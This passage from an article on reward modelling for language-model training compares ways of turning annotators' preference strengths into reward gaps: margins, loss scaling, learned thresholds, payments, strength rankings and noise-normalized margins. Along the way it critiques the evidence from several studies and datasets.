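| Margin | −log σ(Δ − *m*) | Sets how far Δ must exceed zero before the penalty fades |
| Scaling | −*m* log σ(Δ) | Counts the pair *m* times |
| Soft label | −*p* log σ(Δ) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−Δ) | Sets a target of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for Δ |
| Regression | (Δ − *w*)² | Sets a target of *w* for Δ |

Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose the person in the three-answer example labels every choice between A and B "better" and every choice between B and C "slightly better". Fitting each pair separately with these margins gives gaps of 3.9 and 1.6 instead of Bradley-Terry's 2 and 1, which moves B from 67% to 70% of the way from A to C. With a margin of 3 for "better", B would be at 75%. The labels are the same in both cases, so the spacing depends partly on the developer's choice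 of margins.

Scaling a pair's loss, say by 3, leaves its best-fitting reward gap unchanged if annotators give the pair the same grade whichever answer they choose. The multiplier matters only when the network can't fit every pair. It then makes the network fit pairs with strong preferences more closely, at the expense of the others.

Developers also assign different numbers to the same strength labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiply the loss by 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset called INF-ORM, in which the language model GPT-4o graded the pairs and the corresponding values are 10, 3 and 1.

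### What graded labels contain

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked three to five annotators to grade each pair on six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw grades was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after they kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs where the annotators still disagreed or their average grade was a tie. The remaining labels are consistent, but much of that consistency comes from the selection.

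On these cleaned labels, adding a margin left the RewardBench score at 91.5%, while scaling the loss raised it to 92.7%. This favours using preference strength as a measure of a comparison's importance over using it as a distance between rewards, although a benchmark of rankings can't test distances directly.

The grades also depend on who collects them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators through two companies. One company's annotators most often chose "better", while the other's, who worked on prompts in languages other than English, mostly gave hedged grades. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. A fixed margin would treat the whole difference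 as a difference in strength of preference.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds between grades during training, along with the rewards. In their model, the probability that an annotator gives grade *k* or a stronger one in favour of an answer is σ(Δ − ζₖ), where Δ is the answer's reward minus its rival's and ζₖ is the threshold for grade *k*. If the threshold for "better" is 2, an answer with a reward 2 higher than its rival's is graded "better" or "much better" half the time. One version of this method had the best average score in seven of twelve comparisons across base models, datasets and benchmarks. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. When thresholds were added to an already trained reward model, at most 49% of predictions were within one level.

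The learned thresholds remove an arbitrary choice, but they still measure strength in units of noise. Suppose annotators catch a spelling slip 99% of the time and nearly always rate the correct version only slightly better, while they catch a dose error 60% of the time and then rate the correct version "much better". Fitting the spelling choices requires a reward gap large enough to make the preference nearly certain, so the threshold for "much better" has to be higher still. But a gap that reaches that threshold 60% of the time would almost never lead annotators to prefer the wrong dose. The formula can't fit both sets of ratings, because it treats people as more consistent about whatever matters more.

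Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the labels by shifting anywhere from a quarter to all of the grades by one level. The average RewardBench score stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. They attribute this to the thresholds absorbing the errors. The result also means that a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned the right strengths of preference.

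Some labels may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who have a stable preference, those who form one while answering, and those who have none but must still respond. Annotators in all three groups will give a grade when asked for one.

### Paying for better answers

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, instead of asking for grades. The data cover more than 25,000 pairs of answers from public collections of chatbot conversations. The labelers said that choosing the better answer and naming an amount as well took about 6–10% longer than only choosing. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, because some people name larger sums in general, and published the data as CardinalPrefs.

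The payments at least reflect obvious differences in quality. One of the highest payments, 6.34, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures. One of the lowest, 0.13, was for replacing an accurate but chatty explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal one.

For training, they replaced Bradley-Terry with a regression that fits the reward gap as closely as possible to the payment. This can handle both the slip and the dose error. If 60% of labelers notice the error and would pay 100 to fix it, and the rest miss it and would pay 0, the fitted gap is 60. A developer still learns nothing from payments about an error that every labeler misses.

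Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments, each comparing a version of DPO that fits payments with ordinary DPO, which uses only the choices.

The first experiment tested the method against people's own decisions. Labelers saw two models that differed on just three prompts, gave both choices and payments for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on choices (N = 401). The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where payments were right 91.7% of the time and choices 33.3%. These figures sum to more than 100% because either model counted as right when a labeler was indifferent. This is the most direct evidence for payments, because a separate judgment about whole models confirmed the trade-offs they implied. However, the test covered only three prompts at a time, and the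 same labelers gave both the payments and the overall verdict, so they could have reached the verdict by adding up their payments.

The second experiment trained a chatbot on labels simulated by an existing reward model. The payment-style labels gave that model's exact reward gaps, while the ordinary labels gave only the winner. The average reward was 50% higher with the exact gaps, and 2,000 training steps with them outperformed 14,000 steps of ordinary DPO. This shows how much strength of preference would help if people could report it without error.

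The third used the real payments to train the same chatbot:

| Measure | Trained on payments | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| The same, for differences of style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The results fit the theory, since the model trained on payments did somewhat worse on style and better where labelers would pay more. But both models were close to chance on the unweighted measure, and both lost the large majority of their comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Whitfill and Slocum report these rates without margins of error, so the gain of 2.1 points is only suggestive.

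### Problems with the payment method

The labelers never paid anything, so they could have overstated what they would pay. If everyone overstated by the same factor, only the unit would change. Exaggerating more for improvements that sound important, such as safety fixes, would distort the trade-offs that the method is supposed to measure.

Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to give people a reason to report honestly what something is worth to them. A person states the most they would pay, a random draw sets the price, and they buy at that price if it is no higher than their limit. Someone who misstates their limit risks paying too much if they overstate it or missing a good deal if they understate it. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this procedure to ask people what they would pay, up to $10, for a weekly subscription to each of several chatbots, but its payments were also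 hypothetical, so participants didn't have this incentive to be honest. The same participants ranked the chatbots and rated them from 0 to 100, so researchers could check how closely the different measures of strength agree.

Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money, so a $5 payment reflects five times the improvement that a $1 payment does. Suppes and Winet's payment procedure required only that people pay more for larger improvements. Payments that rise with the square root of the benefit would meet that requirement but violate linearity. If one medical correction is worth 100 and a small improvement 0.2, a labeler paying this way would pay 10 for the correction and about 0.45 for each small improvement. The labeler would then pay more in total for thirty small improvements than for the correction (13.4 against 10), although the thirty are worth only 6 together. Labelers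 with a limited budget could compress their largest payments in this way.

Two of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments against Bradley-Terry are weaker than the experiments. The first is that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution for the payments, whereas the actual distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated choices between the same two answers. It doesn't restrict how the gaps between answers vary across pairs, which depends on the pairs the developer collects. If every pair consisted of nearly equal answers, all the payments would be small, and Bradley-Terry could still be exactly right.

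The second argument is that rewards trained on payments predicted new payments with a 56% smaller mean squared error than rewards trained on choices. This comparison depends on units. Suppose the true payments for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 gets their relative sizes exactly right, yet its mean squared error is 4.7, while a model that predicts 1.5 for every pair has learned nothing about relative size and has an error of only 0.9. Bradley-Terry's rewards are in units of noise and the payments are in standard deviations, so the comparison is fair only after rescaling one of them. Afsharrad and colleagues also found that their method reduced the average size of ranking errors by 87%, but this result has the same weakness. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on units, fell by 35%.

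### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* uses only the order of preference strengths, so the numbers themselves don't have to be meaningful. It relies on Suppes and Winet's theorem about comparisons of differences.

The method works as follows:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups within which the strength signal means the same thing, for example by annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.
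3. Add an artificial item with a strength of zero at the bottom of the ranking, so that every preferred answer has to beat its rival.
4. Fit rewards that make these rankings as probable as possible.

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Suppose a group contains two comparisons with reward gaps *s*₁ and *s*₂. The probability that the first ranks above the second, and both above zero, is

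[*e*^*s*₁ / (*e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂ + 1)] · [*e*^*s*₂ / (*e*^*s*₂ + 1)].

With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With two or more, it also favors a larger reward gap for the stronger preference. The developer therefore doesn't have to specify how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better", but does have to assume logistic noise in the ranking of strengths. *ResponseRank* acknowledges that the method identifies rewards under the same conditions as Bradley-Terry.

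To measure success, *ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation, the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted utility differences. Unlike mean squared error, it doesn't depend on the unit of utility, and mistakes about which answer is better don't affect it. But it requires the true utilities, which are normally available only in simulations.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. With all the data, it achieved a distance correlation of 0.56–0.68, against 0.50–0.53 for Bradley-Terry. When the simulated annotators worked at different speeds and the method ranked all their response times together instead of within groups, the correlation fell to 0.33–0.42. Shuffling the response times lowered it further, to 0.23–0.27. Both ranges are below Bradley-Terry's, so adding a bad measure of preference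 strength can give worse results than using choices alone.

The tests on real data used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of answers. They compared three signals on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench:

| Signal | Result compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not significant (*p* = 0.41) |
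| Response time | Poor, and worse than stated strength |

With agreement, the method also matched Bradley-Terry using about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement among different people measures how widely they share a preference, and they can all share a slight one. Contested labels are also more likely to be wrong, so ranking them lower could improve accuracy even if it taught the model nothing about strength. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the reward gaps are right, though it is good evidence for using agreement to rank answers.

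The poor result for response times does not refute the theory that people choose faster when they care more. MultiPref's recorded times also included the time annotators spent grading and justifying their choices. Stated strength may also have done badly because it had only two levels, and the method can rank two comparisons only if their levels differ.

### When margins identify the noise

Strength labels might also help when annotators are noisier on some prompts than on others, a difference that choices alone can't reveal. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether fixed margins can reveal it. In their model, each comparison has a score

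*t* = (Δ − *m*) / *q*,

where *m* is the known margin for its strength label and *q* is the unknown size of the noise on the prompt.

They prove that the scores determine *q* and all the reward gaps exactly when no assignment of one number to each answer reproduces every margin as a difference. In the three-answer example, suppose the margins are 2 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 3 for C over A. Giving A, B and C the numbers 0, 2 and 3 reproduces all three margins, so *q* remains unknown. Now suppose that both smaller steps have a margin of 2 and the full step still has 3. No three numbers fit, because 2 + 2 is not 3. The reward gaps must cancel around the triangle, which leaves

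*t*(B, A) + *t*(C, B) − *t*(C, A) = −(2 + 2 − 3)/*q* = −1/*q*.

If the left side is −0.5, *q* is 2.

If we think of each answer as a point and each comparison as a line between two points, the condition requires a closed loop whose margins don't cancel. Two comparisons of the same pair with different strength labels also count as a loop. A prompt with only one comparison can't meet the condition.

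This limits the result's usefulness. Strength labels that behave like true utility differences add up around every loop, so they can never identify the noise. Labels that don't add up can identify it, but they may fail to add up only because the form has no grade above "much better". The theorem also assumes the scores are known, while a dataset contains only choices and grades.

Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found that the condition held for none of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data and 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. They therefore use a network to estimate the noise from features of the prompt, and they don't claim that the estimate is the true noise.

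The method still improved training. In their test on 800 prompts, with another reward model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with margins, estimated noise and an adjustment for length beat ordinary DPO 65% of the time. Without the noise estimate, it won 57% of the time. Fixed margins alone contributed little. With them, the same chatbot won 55% of the time and a smaller one won 51%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

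The same paper tests whether grades predict how other annotators will choose. For each HelpSteer3 pair, Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator's grade and looked at cases where the others agreed on the better answer. The annotator set aside agreed with them 96% of the time when their grades were weak and 100% when they were stronger. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues had already removed pairs whose three most similar grades differed by more than two points. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so a grade of 2 is at least three points from any grade favoring the other answer, and the two can't both be among the three grades that passed the filter. If the test used the filtered grades, as the number of annotators per pair suggests, the perfect agreement follows from the filter.

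### Which signals to use for what

Annotator agreement has the best record for improving a reward model's rankings, and using it takes little extra work where several people already label each pair. But a developer who wants to weigh one answer against another has no good reason to treat the level of agreement as a measure of how much better one answer is.

Grades such as "slightly better" are useful as weights and for catching careless labels. Before turning them into margins, a developer should test whether they add up across comparisons and whether annotators from different companies use them in the same way. It is safer to learn thresholds, or to use rankings within each annotator's work, than to assign numbers to the grades in advance. Using response times in language-model training is not yet justified, at least when annotators have other questions to answer.

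Payments are the most promising signal for deciding which prompts matter most, because they are the only one here that anyone has tested against people's preferences between whole models. A developer could repeat that test at little expense, using real money and larger sets of prompts, and collecting the payments and the preferences between models from different people.

None of these signals has passed a direct test on choices between a sure answer and a gamble. Suppose the person in the three-answer example would pay $5 to replace A with B and $3 to replace B with C. These payments put B 62.5% of the way from A to C, just above the 60% average of the developer's other system. If the second payment were $3.50, B would fall to 59% and the decision would reverse. The person's own choice between B and an even chance of A or C puts B at 50%. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as another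 way to collect cardinal labels, which would let a developer check the payments against the kind of decision the trained policy has to make.
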